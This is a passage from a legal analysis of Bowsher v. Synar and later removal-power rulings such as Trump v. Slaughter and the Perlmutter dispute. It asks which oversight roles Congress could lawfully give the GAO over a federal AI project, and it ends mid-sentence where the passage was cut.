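Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the removal clause was irrelevant and that the Comptroller General was an agent of Congress because of his regular duties. Of the five duties the statute gave him for investigating public spending, four expressly mentioned Congress. He could lend his staff to a committee for up to a year. Congress had also described him more than once as its agent or as part of the legislative branch.

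Stevens continued that the budget cuts were policy that bound the nation, and that Congress can make such policy only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the President. Congress may delegate the job to an executive department or an independent agency, because it then gives up some of its own power, but not to one of its houses, a committee or an employee, because it could then keep the power while avoiding the constitutional procedure.

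Stevens also doubted that calling the job "executive" helped much. If a court struck down the Act's main procedure, a fallback procedure would have Congress itself enact the budget offices' figures. Everyone would call that legislation, yet on Burger's reasoning the same decision became execution when the Comptroller General made it. Stevens compared such functions to a chameleon because their character depends on who performs them. Burger did not respond to this point.

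White found Stevens's view of the Comptroller General puzzling because the President also has a duty to give Congress information, and nobody thinks this makes him part of Congress. Justice Harry Blackmun, the other dissenter, stressed that the President appoints the Comptroller General and that Congress could not hope to control him tightly. Stevens answered well that the President also appoints the Librarian of Congress, and that the law guarantees the research independence of the Library's Congressional Research Service. Yet few people would think that Congress could let that service, which writes reports for members, decide the budget cuts.

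It is harder to say where Stevens would draw the line. He accepted that the Capitol Police, who work for Congress, may make arrests, which are binding. He called the power to set the budget cuts enormously important, which could suggest that a legislative agency may make smaller decisions. But the decision that Congress wrongly made in *Chadha* affected only one immigrant, so a legislative agency's order to stop training a single model would probably fail on Stevens's reasoning as well.

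Under Burger's reasoning, Congress might be able to fix the constitutional problem by repealing the removal clause in section 703, but under Stevens's reasoning, repeal would make no difference because the GAO would still work for Congress. Burger's opinion is binding, but a law that depended on repeal would be open to challenge on Stevens's ground.

### Which law should give way

If an officer removable by Congress could not set the cuts, the Court could have struck down either his role in the 1985 Act or the 1921 clause that let Congress remove him. Blackmun thought the removal clause was the obvious choice, because he considered it a cumbersome relic and the 1985 Act one of the most important federal laws in decades. The House and the Senate had both told the Court that they preferred to lose the removal clause.

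The lower court had struck down the 1985 Act because that was the law the plaintiffs had challenged. Blackmun objected that this made the outcome depend on who sued first. If the Comptroller General had gone to court fifteen minutes before Synar and asked for a ruling against the removal clause, the budget cuts would presumably have survived. He also cited *Glidden v. Zdanok*, a 1962 case about two specialized courts whose authority to give advisory opinions was incompatible with their constitutional status. A majority of the justices who heard that case had thought that, if necessary, the courts should lose that minor power rather than their status. White agreed with Blackmun that if either the removal clause or the 1985 Act had to go, it should be the clause.

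Burger gave two reasons for leaving the removal provision in place. First, striking it down would change the Comptroller General's office and perhaps make him subservient to the executive branch, which would affect every other duty Congress had given him. Bowsher's lawyer had suggested at the hearing that the President might then be able to remove him. Second, the lower court had doubted that the 1985 Act would have passed without a Comptroller General whom Congress could remove, because the House wanted protection from OMB.

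Burger's other reason was the fallback procedure. If a court invalidated the Comptroller General's role, the budget offices' joint report would go to a temporary committee of all the members of the House and Senate Budget Committees. The committee had five days to put the figures into a joint resolution, and both houses then had to vote on it without amendments. If the President signed it, the figures became the basis for his order. Because Congress had provided for this situation, Burger thought the Court did not need to weigh the two laws against each other.

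Blackmun was right that this begs the question. The fallback set out what would happen if the Court struck down the main procedure, which doesn't help decide whether the Court should do so. Burger's worry about the office is more persuasive. If the Comptroller General had lost the removal clause but kept the power to execute a major law, the President might have been able to dismiss him, and Congress could have kept its budget cuts but lost its own auditor. White and Blackmun thought Congress could still protect him from dismissal at will, but they relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court has since overruled.

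The Court therefore did not say how it would choose between two such laws if Congress had written no fallback. A law that gave the GAO a doubtful power over an AI project ought to include a fallback, so that a judge would not have to guess what should happen if a court struck the power down. In the invented example of a model at the Department of Energy, Congress would need to decide whether the Secretary could then use the model without the Comptroller General's certificate or would have to wait for someone else's decision.

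### What the Court left open

Burger did not rule on any of the GAO's other powers. In a footnote he listed five duties that Congress had given the Comptroller General since 1921: suing for the release of money that the President had withheld, imposing civil penalties under a 1975 energy law, serving on the board that oversaw federal loan guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler, serving on the board of the United States Railway Association, and deciding bid protests. He used the list only to show how much a change in the office might disrupt.

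Blackmun thought that many of these duties failed the majority's own test, as did some of the oldest ones, such as approving warrants for spending, settling claims by and against the government, and deciding conclusively whether a payment was legal. The Comptroller General had done all of these since 1921. White concluded that, on the majority's theory, the removal clause had been unconstitutional from the day Congress passed it. But Stevens noted that his own reasoning need not call into question the many functions that fall short of making policy for the nation.

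The civil penalties look like the hardest item on Burger's list to defend, because an official who fines someone interprets a law, finds facts and imposes a binding result. Lawsuits are a closer question, because a judge makes the binding decision. But the enforcement powers that the Court denied to the Federal Election Commission in *Buckley v. Valeo* included bringing lawsuits, and a suit by the Comptroller General against a department is similar in some ways. Bid protests later led to separate court rulings.

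The Court also left several questions about the Comptroller General's position undecided:

- It did not strike down the removal clause, which is still in force. If Congress ever used it, a dismissed Comptroller General could try to challenge the dismissal, and nobody knows whether a court would hear the case.
- It did not decide whether he could execute laws if Congress repealed the clause.
- It did not consider whether the Act gave away too much of Congress's power, whoever received it. The lower court had said that it did not.

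The opinion does not criticize CBO's part in the procedure. CBO estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts much as the Comptroller General did, but its figures were not binding until he adopted them. This suggests that a legislative agency may do technical work that an executive officer then uses, though the Court's silence is weak authority for that conclusion.

### After the ruling

The Court suspended its judgment for up to 60 days to let Congress use the fallback. House precedents reprinted in the Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law's *Bowsher v. Synar, 478 U.S. 714 (1986)* show that the Speaker announced the creation of the temporary committee on July 14. The House passed the joint resolution on July 17, ten days after the ruling, so the 1986 cuts stood.

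A week later Bowsher told the House Committee on Government Operations that, for future years, he preferred to keep the fallback, under which Congress made the cuts itself. He could also accept a role in which his report was only advice to an executive official. He opposed letting the President remove the Comptroller General, which was one way to restore the GAO's power, because Congress relied on the agency's impartial advice. He also opposed a proposal to let the Comptroller General sue if the President's order broke the law, since the ruling had made such suits constitutionally doubtful.

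Bowsher acknowledged that the decision might affect other GAO powers. He asked Congress to study the opinion before passing any law on those powers and not to attach such a law to emergency budget legislation.

Some people argued that the 60-day suspension still required the Comptroller General to issue a binding report for fiscal 1987 on August 25, but he declined. The GAO did review the budget offices' new joint report, this time at Congress's request, and published the results on September 4 as *Budget Reductions for FY 1987* (1986). A week later, *The General Accounting Office's Review of the OMB/CBO Initial Report* (1986) explained where the agency disagreed. The GAO expected the economy to grow by 2.8 percent in 1987, while CBO expected 3.2 percent and OMB 3.7 percent. It agreed with CBO that defense spending would be $5 billion lower than OMB believed.

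In September the GAO did much the same analysis as in January. In January its disagreements with the budget offices had changed the amounts the President had to cut, but now Congress could use or ignore them.

In September 1987 Congress passed a new version of the Act that had OMB set the final figures. Three weeks later OMB (1987) published its calculation of the cuts for fiscal 1988. The GAO's part came afterward, and LegiStorm, which tracks Congress, lists a GAO report of December 15, 1987 on whether that year's cuts complied with the Act.

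This put OMB, which the House had distrusted in 1985, in charge of the decisive figures. In October 1989, OMB (1989) reported cuts of $16.1 billion. In the same report its director, Richard Darman, regretted that Congress had not passed a deficit-reduction bill that would have made the cuts unnecessary. He was arguing with Congress about the budget while his office decided the size of the cuts.

Congress replaced the system in 1990 with the Budget Enforcement Act, but OMB kept much of its power over the estimates. The members who negotiated the final text blamed *Bowsher* for this in a statement quoted in the Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law. They worried that OMB "has not always shown complete objectivity in its estimates". They had considered having Congress enact CBO's estimates as part of each spending law, and they recommended doing so if OMB ever abused its position.

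## Whether the President can remove the head of a legislative agency

Section 703 lets Congress remove a Comptroller General and gives the President no power to do so alone. In May 2025, however, President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who heads another legislative agency. A year later the Supreme Court greatly widened his power to dismiss officers who execute the law. The courts have not settled whether that power extends to the heads of legislative agencies, and the answer may depend on what work Congress gives those agencies.

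### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five members, who serve seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Under a 1914 law, the President could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he alleged none of those causes and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

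Slaughter sued and won in the district court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend that ruling because *Humphrey's Executor* had settled the same question about the same agency in 1935. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling and took the case before the appeals court had decided the appeal. On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled for Trump, six to three.

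Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one President. No President can carry out the laws alone, so his officers use his power on his behalf and he answers to the voters for what they do. Roberts reasoned that if the President could not dismiss these officers, they could use his power against his wishes. He also relied on the debate of 1789 about the Secretary of Foreign Affairs. The House deleted a clause that made the Secretary removable by the President, because some members feared the clause would seem to grant a power the President already had.

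The 1935 Court had avoided this reasoning by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts thought these labels disguised ordinary executive power. He treated the FTC's work as executive when it writes rules that have the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. He quoted *Bowsher*, which had described interpreting a law to carry it out as the essence of execution and had kept Congress's officer away from the budget cuts for that reason. The President now has control over the FTC on the same reasoning.

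Roberts's opinion for the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* except on one point, that the President need not be able to dismiss the heads of an agency that exercises no executive power at all.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Parliament had often limited the King's power to dismiss his officers, so she saw no reason to think the founders gave the President unlimited power to do so. Alexander Hamilton, arguing for the Constitution, had written that the Senate would have to consent to removals. Sotomayor added that since 1887 Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had built agencies on the FTC's model.

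She had a good point that the Congress of 1789, in recognizing the President's power to dismiss a cabinet secretary, did not necessarily decide that no later Congress could limit it. Her defense of *Humphrey's Executor* was weaker, because the 1935 ruling depended on the claim that the FTC had no executive power, and she did not argue that the claim was true of today's FTC.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried about the result. Congress gave agencies such as the FTC broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it believed the President would not control them. The President now controls them, and Congress would probably need two thirds of both houses to override his veto and take those powers back.

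### Commissions after the ruling

Before *Slaughter*, the usual answer to *Bowsher* was an independent commission inside the executive branch. Congress could have created an AI safety commission, let the President appoint its members, protected them from dismissal without cause, and required their approval before the Department of Energy used its model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was an obvious template, but Sotomayor listed it among the bodies that *Slaughter* would probably turn into ordinary executive agencies.

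The Court's decision formally covered only the FTC. But dozens of commissions have similar protections against removal, and these now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI safety commission that approved or forbade the use of a model would almost certainly exercise executive power.

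The likely remedy makes things worse for Congress. Roberts noted that in earlier cases of this kind the Court had struck down the unlawful protection against removal and left the rest of the law in force. An AI safety commission would then keep its power over the model, but the President could dismiss any member who was about to vote against him. The commission might restrain no one, while the department could still reassure the public by saying that a commission had approved the model.

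Requiring both parties to have seats on the commission would not help much either, since the President could dismiss the other party's members. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two members left, both Republicans.

Congress could still write procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members) before a commission can act, or more than a simple majority to make a decision. A quorum helps if the law forbids the department to use the model without the commission's approval, because a President who dismisses too many members then blocks his own project until the Senate confirms replacements. If the commission instead has to vote to stop the project, the same dismissals leave it running.

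### What the Court left undecided

Near the end of his opinion, Roberts wrote that the Court did not need to define the limits of executive power because the FTC was well inside them. He noted that not every body Congress creates has such power, giving the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples. He cited the passage in *Buckley v. Valeo* that contrasts the power to bring lawsuits with the power to investigate and inform, which may merely help Congress legislate. He also set aside the Federal Reserve and specialized courts such as the Tax Court. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part.

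The Court did not expressly reserve the question of legislative agencies. It came closest in an earlier sentence, which Thomas did join, saying that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" as long as it does not impose them on the President. That describes the GAO's auditing well, but no legislative agency was involved in the case, so the sentence is only a strong hint about how the justices would rule.

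The Court did decide about the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she disputes. The law allows him to dismiss a governor only for cause. Five justices upheld that rule because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the national banks of the early republic, whose managers the President did not control. They also held that Trump should have given Cook notice and a chance to respond, and that a court could keep her in office while she sued. For now the Federal Reserve is the only exception to *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

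A new AI safety commission would have trouble using that exception, since no early Congress created anything like it. The Comptroller General has an early predecessor, but it is not a very helpful one. The First Congress set up a Comptroller of the Treasury to settle the government's accounts, and the 1921 Act abolished the post and gave its work to the GAO. Sotomayor quoted Madison's remark that such an officer, whose work was partly judicial, perhaps should not serve at the President's pleasure. Roberts replied that Madison had proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President". On Roberts's reading, a Comptroller General who relied on this history would be comparing himself to an officer whom the President could dismiss. The comparison matters less for the GAO's investigations and reports to Congress, which were not part of the Treasury comptroller's job.

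### The dismissals at the Library of Congress

The Library of Congress is the research arm of Congress and the national library. It contains the Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, helps write rules about them, and advises Congress. The President appoints the Librarian of Congress for ten years with the Senate's consent. The Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office.

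On May 8, 2025, Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. His press secretary said she had done "quite concerning things" in the pursuit of diversity policies and had put inappropriate books in the library for children, according to *The May Massacre* (2025), an account by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

The next day the Register, Shira Perlmutter, released an early version of a report on whether companies may train generative AI on copyrighted works. She concluded that some of this training was probably lawful without permission but some probably required a license. The day after that, a Saturday, a White House official emailed her to say she had lost her job. Perlmutter alleges that Trump dismissed her because he disagreed with the report.

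Trump then named Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian, and Blanche named another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, as acting Register. Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen, had already taken over as acting Librarian under the Library's regulations. Perlmutter kept working and sued. She told the court that, as far as she knew, nobody at the Library had recognized Blanche.

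### A legislative agency that also regulates

Both sides could find support in earlier rulings, because the Library does two kinds of work. In *Intercollegiate Broadcasting System v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2012), a company challenged the Librarian's appointment of the three officials who set copyright royalties. Under the Constitution, only a court, the President or the head of a department can appoint lesser officers, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the Library was a department. The court held that it was, reasoning that writing copyright rules, applying the law to particular parties and setting rates were jobs for an executive agency, and that the Library was part of the executive branch when it did them. The court acknowledged that other parts of the Library, such as the Congressional Research Service, work mainly for Congress.

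The same court repeated the point in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024). Two industry groups had challenged a Library rule that lets people bypass digital locks on medical devices to repair them. The court let the suit proceed and described the Library as "squarely a component of the Executive Branch" when it regulates copyright. In 2026 the court rejected the groups' challenge, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*.

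The administration relied on these rulings in its application to the Supreme Court, *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025), where it argued that the Librarian and the Register are both executive officers. On this view, Trump could dismiss Hayden and name Blanche to replace her, and Blanche could then dismiss Perlmutter. The administration also argued that a court could award Perlmutter only back pay, even if her dismissal was unlawful, according to Howe (2025) on SCOTUSblog, a Supreme Court news site.

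Perlmutter replied that Congress treats the Library as part of the legislative branch. She argued that the Federal Vacancies Reform Act applies only to executive agencies, so Trump could not use it to name Blanche acting Librarian, and Blanche therefore could not dismiss her.

### The appeals court's ruling

The district court refused in July 2025 to protect Perlmutter while the case went on. On September 10 a panel of the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to order the officials she had sued, other than Trump, not to interfere with her work. Judge Florence Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, gave two main reasons in *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025).

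The first concerned the statutes. Unless Congress provides otherwise, only the person who appoints an officer can remove her. The Librarian appoints the Register, so only a lawful Librarian could dismiss Perlmutter, and Blanche probably was not one. Pan reviewed the definitions in the federal code and found that Congress repeatedly lists the Library separately from executive agencies.

Pan's other reason was constitutional. If Perlmutter's account is true, the President punished a legislative branch officer for advice she gave to Congress. Pan called this "akin to the President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". She accepted that some of the Register's duties might be executive, but thought they did not amount to substantial executive power, because the Register mainly advises Congress and works under close supervision.

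Judge Justin Walker dissented, pointing to the Register's regulatory work. She examines and registers copyright claims, can make rules, and has some oversight of the officials who set royalties. The Supreme Court had recently let the removals of several officers take effect while they sued, reasoning that the government suffers more when an officer keeps using executive power against the President's wishes than the officer suffers from being out of work. Walker thought this reasoning applied to any officer with even a little executive power, including one the President had dismissed unlawfully.

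*Slaughter* has made Pan's constitutional argument harder to defend. Roberts rejected the idea that a power can be partly executive. As an example of the confusion that *Humphrey's Executor* had caused, he cited the question of whether agencies with "some executive power, but not a lot" deserve protection. A judge who follows him may be reluctant to accept that the Register's executive duties are too small to matter. Pan's reading of the statutes avoids this problem because it depends on who had the authority to dismiss Perlmutter, and *Slaughter* did not decide whether the President can directly dismiss an officer whom somebody else appoints.

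The full D.C. Circuit declined on October 1 to reconsider the panel's order protecting Perlmutter. The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order, and the Court put off a decision until it had ruled in *Slaughter* and *Cook*. On June 30, 2026, the day after those rulings, it refused. The justices wrote in a two-sentence decision that this was "not a ruling on the merits", Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* reported. Perlmutter stayed in office, but the justices did not say whether the Library's officers belong to Congress or the President.

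The case then returned to the D.C. Circuit. The administration has urged the court to let it remove Perlmutter, arguing that the decision in Cook's favor does not entitle her to stay in office while she sues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

### The Comptroller General's position

Trump has not tried to dismiss a Comptroller General. Gene Dodaro stayed in office for more than seven months after Hayden's dismissal, until his term ended, and Trump then sought a successor through the Senate. The administration also justifies disregarding the GAO's opinions on withheld money by describing the agency as part of Congress. To dismiss a Comptroller General, it would need to argue instead that he is an executive officer. It could try to reconcile the two positions by arguing, as it might about the Library, that an agency can work for Congress in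 some roles and execute the law in others.

The table compares the officers in these disputes.

| Officer | Appointed by | Removal rule in the statute | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC commissioner | President and Senate | President, for three listed causes | President may dismiss at will |
| Federal Reserve governor | President and Senate | President, for cause | Rule upheld |
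| Librarian of Congress | President and Senate | None | Trump dismissed Hayden in 2025 |
| Register of Copyrights | Librarian | None | Perlmutter in office while she sues |
| Comptroller General | President and Senate | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution for five listed causes | No President has tried to dismiss one |

The Comptroller General has better protection than the Librarian. The rule that protected Perlmutter is that the power to remove goes with the power to appoint unless Congress provides otherwise. That rule would seem to let the President dismiss a Librarian, though Pan's panel did not decide whether Hayden's dismissal was lawful. Congress provided otherwise for the Comptroller General in section 703. Trump also could not use the Vacancies Act to install a Justice Department official at the GAO, as he tried to do at the Library, because the Act excludes the GAO.

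Section 703 does not protect an acting Comptroller General from removal. If the previous Comptroller General designated her, though, Pan's reasoning would still help her, because the President did not appoint her. Congress could settle the question by extending the removal rules to anyone acting in the post.

These protections are strongest while the Comptroller General only investigates and reports. Section 703 is a statute, and *Slaughter* holds that a statute cannot stop the President from dismissing an officer who exercises executive power on the President's behalf. If Congress gives the Comptroller General an executive job, a court may therefore strike down the job, as in *Bowsher*, and the President may claim the right to dismiss him.

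Suppose the law on the Department of Energy's model requires the Comptroller General's certificate before the Secretary can use it, and the Comptroller General is about to refuse. A contractor could sue and would probably get the requirement struck down. The President could instead dismiss the Comptroller General immediately, arguing that anyone who can block the use of the model is exercising executive power. The Comptroller General would then have to go to court to get his job back. Perlmutter waited four months for an order protecting her, and a similar wait could be longer than the time between a model's final tests and its first use.

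The court would also have to choose a remedy. In *Bowsher*, the justices struck down the Comptroller General's disputed duties and left the office unchanged. In more recent cases about executive agencies, they have instead ended the officer's protection from removal and let the officer keep the duties. If a court did that here, the President would gain control of an auditor whose other reports go to Congress, including reports on the same AI project. Burger raised a similar concern in 1986.

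A court might well see that the newer remedy does not suit an officer who works for Congress, but the drafter of an AI law does not have to rely on that. The law could provide that if a court finds that the Comptroller General may not perform one of his duties under it, that duty lapses and the rules on his appointment and removal remain in force. Such a clause would not stop a President from trying to dismiss him, but judges would know that Congress would rather lose the duty than those rules.

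## How to tell inquiry from execution of the law

A drafter who wants to keep the Comptroller General out of executive work has to be able to recognize it. *Bowsher* helps only partly, because Chief Justice Burger did not say exactly what made the budget report executive. Rulings on an election commission, two airports and a sewer contract clarify some of what he left open.

### The powers of the Federal Election Commission

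Leaders of Congress chose four of the six voting members of the first Federal Election Commission. Senator James Buckley of New York, former senator Eugene McCarthy and several others sued in January 1975, according to the Commission's summary of the case. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered, group by group, which of the Commission's powers Congress's appointees could hold.

| Group | What the Commission could do | Open to Congress's appointees? |
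|---|---|---|
| Information | Receive and publish reports, investigate | Yes |
| Filling in the statute | Write rules, give advisory opinions | No |
| Securing compliance | Hold hearings, decide who qualified for public money or even for federal office, sue | No |

The Court allowed the investigations because Congress could have given the same work to one of its own committees. It quoted an earlier ruling that lawmakers need information to legislate well and that people often ignore mere requests for it or answer them incompletely. The power to inquire therefore includes some means of compelling disclosure, and a legislative agency that can demand documents is still only investigating.

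The Court treated lawsuits differently because it saw them as the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law, and the Constitution makes the President responsible for faithfully executing the law. It accepted that the rules, opinions and eligibility decisions looked more legislative or judicial than the lawsuits did, but it still would not let Congress's appointees make them, because each was "a significant governmental duty exercised pursuant to a public law". A drafter therefore gains little by arguing that a binding task is not typically executive.

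A power's name also does not determine whether it is inquiry or execution of the law. The Commission's opinions were called advisory, but the law presumed that a candidate who followed one in good faith was complying, so the Commission could in effect give permission.

The rules on public money for presidential campaigns are the closest parallel to a GAO role in an AI project. The Commission certified to the Secretary of the Treasury how much each candidate was due, and the Secretary had to pay that amount. After the election, the Commission audited the campaigns. If it decided that a candidate had received too much or misspent the money, the candidate had to repay it.

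The Court did not discuss these repayments separately, but they seem to belong with the eligibility decisions. Auditors who report that a campaign misspent $100,000 are conducting an inquiry, but if their finding requires the campaign to repay that amount, they are applying the law to it.

*Buckley* does not cover the Comptroller General directly, because it depended on who appointed the commissioners, and the President appoints the Comptroller General. But *Bowsher* bars him from any power that Congress itself does not have, so for the GAO, much as for the Commission, the question is whether Congress could do the same thing itself without passing a law.

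### A veto over Washington's airports

In the 1980s the federal government owned two large commercial airports: National, a few miles from the Capitol, and Dulles, much farther out in Virginia. The Secretary of Transportation wanted to transfer both to a regional authority that could borrow money for construction. Some House members feared that the authority would move flights from National to Dulles, and Congress looked for a way to keep a veto over the authority's main decisions.

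One draft of the law created a review board of three representatives, three senators and the Comptroller General. The Justice Department advised that this would be unconstitutional because the board was in reality a committee of Congress plus the Comptroller General, who was "clearly a legislative officer". Congress then gave the seats to nine of its own members, who were to act "in their individual capacities" as representatives of airport users, though the law did not require them to use the airports. They could veto the authority's budget, bond issues, regulations, construction plan and choice of chief executive.

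In 1988 the authority adopted a plan for a new terminal at National, and the board voted not to disapprove it. People who lived under the flight paths sued. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the board in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). The board's decision not to veto the plan did not matter, because the authority's directors had written the plan knowing that the board could veto it.

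Justice Stevens wrote the opinion and avoided repeating his argument with Burger in *Bowsher* about labels. If the veto was an executive power, he reasoned, an agent of Congress could not hold it. If it was a legislative power, Congress could use it only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the President. The board's veto was unconstitutional either way, because it changed the legal position of people outside the legislative branch.

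Justice White dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Marshall. Virginia and the District of Columbia had set up the authority under their own laws and agreed to the board, and both Congress and the executive branch defended the arrangement. Stevens answered that Congress had made the board a condition of handing over the airports, and that the separation of powers protects the people as a whole, whatever the governments involved agree to. Otherwise, Congress could attach a similar board to almost any program it pays the states to run.

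Stevens had the better argument, since the residents who sued had not agreed to anything. His reasoning also suggests that a company's consent would not make a GAO veto over its work valid, because a company that wants a federal contract will agree to many conditions.

Congress then revised the board but still required the authority to submit certain decisions to it before they could take effect. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit struck down this arrangement too.

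### Five questions to ask about a proposed task

These rulings support a rough test, which a drafter can apply to each task in a bill.

1. *Does the task only inform Congress?* If GAO staff gather facts, judge them and report, the task is safe, even if the report is public and embarrasses a department. But the law must not attach any automatic consequence to what they report.
2. *Must any official obey the result?* An order to a department fails, and so does a report that the department has to adopt. A clause that forbids a department to act until the GAO approves is an order in another form.
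3. *Does it bind private parties?* A fine or a license changes the rights of someone outside the legislative branch, and so does a decision that a company may not compete for a contract.
4. *Does the agency interpret a statute with final effect?* The GAO's lawyers may read a law and publish their reading. The task fails if the department has to accept that reading. A right of appeal to the courts does not cure this. Candidates could ask a court to review the Election Commission's certifications, and the Supreme Court still would not let Congress's appointees issue them.
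5. *Does it sue for the public?* Choosing whom to sue, and for what, is part of enforcing the law. The Comptroller General's power to sue for money that a President has withheld is a surviving and disputed exception.

A task that only informs Congress needs no further checking. If the answer to any of the other questions is yes, Congress should assume that it must give the task to an executive officer or make the decision itself by passing a law.

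The questions follow the majority in *Bowsher*. Stevens's separate opinion, which asked whether an agent of Congress was making policy that binds the nation, would sometimes give a different answer. Suppose a law withholds the last part of a department's budget until the GAO certifies that the department has sent Congress ten required reports. Burger would probably have called this execution of the law, because the auditors would be judging a fact and the Treasury would have to act on their judgment. Stevens might have allowed it, because checking whether the reports were sent involves hardly any policy.

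Relying on that difference would be unwise. Stevens used broader language in his 1991 opinion for the Court, covering any change in the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislative branch. The airport plan in that case concerned one city's airports and was hardly national policy. Since that ruling, the two approaches probably give different results only for very minor or mechanical decisions.

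Stevens's *Bowsher* opinion also contains a useful shortcut: the GAO can probably say in a report whatever the two houses of Congress could properly say in a concurrent resolution. Congress often uses these resolutions to state its views, and they bind nobody outside Congress. For example, a concurrent resolution could declare that the Department of Energy skipped three safety tests, but it could not forbid the department to use its model.

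Some of the GAO's long-standing duties do badly on this test. In a footnote to his *Bowsher* dissent, Justice White observed that the 1921 Act required the Comptroller General to prescribe accounting methods for every executive agency. That is rulemaking, which Congress's appointees may not do under *Buckley*. Congress also requires inspectors general to follow the Comptroller General's auditing standards. These duties may have lasted because almost nobody is injured enough by them to sue. A rule that delayed an expensive AI project would injure someone enough to sue.

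### Bid protests and the automatic pause

The GAO's work on bid protests is close to the line between inquiry and execution of the law, and the executive branch fought over it in court for years. The agency has heard protests informally since about 1921, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. At first it could not hold up a contract while it considered a protest. Procurement officials learned to respond to protests by hurrying to sign the contract and start the work, which made the award expensive to undo. Because the GAO took that cost into account, it often could not recommend a real remedy.

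The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 introduced an automatic pause when a company protests in time. The department must usually hold off awarding the contract, or stop work on it, until the GAO has decided the protest. The GAO then recommends a remedy. The department may refuse, but it must report its reasons, and the Comptroller General must tell Congress about each refusal.

A department can also override the pause. Before it awards the contract, it must find "urgent and compelling circumstances" that will not permit waiting. If it has already awarded the contract, it can instead find that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States.

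The Reagan administration objected to the pause. *Constitutional Problems with the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984* (Roberts, 1984), a memo to the White House counsel, described how a protest would hold up an award until the Comptroller General issued his decision. John Roberts, who wrote it as a young White House lawyer, later wrote the opinion in *Slaughter* as Chief Justice. In March 1985, the budget director told a House subcommittee that the Justice Department had concluded that parts of the Act were unconstitutional (Stockman, 1985, *Testimony of David A. Stockman*).

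The question soon reached the courts. The Army had invited bids to clean and repair sewers at its academy at West Point, and a company called Ameron made the lowest bid. The Army rejected it over a supposed defect in Ameron's bid bond, a guarantee that a bidder will go through with the contract. Ameron protested, but the Army let the work go ahead because it considered the Act's required pause unconstitutional. In *Ameron, Inc. v. US Army Corps of Engineers*, Judge Harold Ackerman (1985) traced the controversy to a secretary's "one little dab of correctional fluid" and ordered the Army to obey the Act.

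The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, first upheld the pause because it found that the Comptroller General was not an agent of Congress. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Bowsher* a few months later, so the Third Circuit reheard the case. Judge Edward Becker (1987), in *Ameron, Inc. v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, upheld the pause for a different reason.

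By then the Army conceded that the Comptroller General could investigate purchases and recommend remedies, and that Congress could have written a pause of fixed length into the law. It challenged only his power to change the length of the pause, which normally lasted up to 90 days. He could end it early if the protest was frivolous or he had finished his work, and extend it if he needed more time. The Army argued that either decision required him to interpret the Act and judge facts, which was how Burger had described execution of the law.

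Becker replied that interpretation alone could not be enough to count as executing the law, since judges interpret laws constantly and officials of Congress and the courts apply statutes in running their own offices. He thought *Bowsher* depended on the Comptroller General's authority to dictate how the President used a power granted by Congress.

The 1984 Act contained nothing like that. The Comptroller General could base the length of the pause only on how long he needed to decide the protest. He had no say in whether the Army needed its sewers repaired or what it should pay. He could not start a case himself, and the Army could reject his recommendation.

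Becker also asked whether Congress could do the same thing without passing a law each time. Its committees issue subpoenas on their own authority. The Supreme Court had also approved laws that make officials report a planned action to Congress and wait a set period before it takes effect. The pause served a similar purpose, because the GAO could best advise on how to make a purchase lawful before it happened. Becker wrote that the pause provisions "compel the executive to listen".

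The pause resembles execution of the law in that officials have to obey it. It was still upheld because it controlled only the timing of an inquiry, within limits that Congress had enacted, and left the substance of the decision to the department.

The Army replied that procurement officers who feared a long pause would try to please the GAO in advance, much as an officer whom Congress can dismiss may try to please Congress. Becker took this seriously enough to rule on the power to extend the pause, although the Comptroller General had not used it in Ameron's case. He thought the override protected the Army well enough. He said less about the company that had won the contract, which also had to stop work and wait.

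The government appealed, and the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* argued that the pause let an agent of Congress intervene in the execution of the law, in direct conflict with *Bowsher*. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but never ruled on it.

Congress has since cut back the two features that were hardest to defend:

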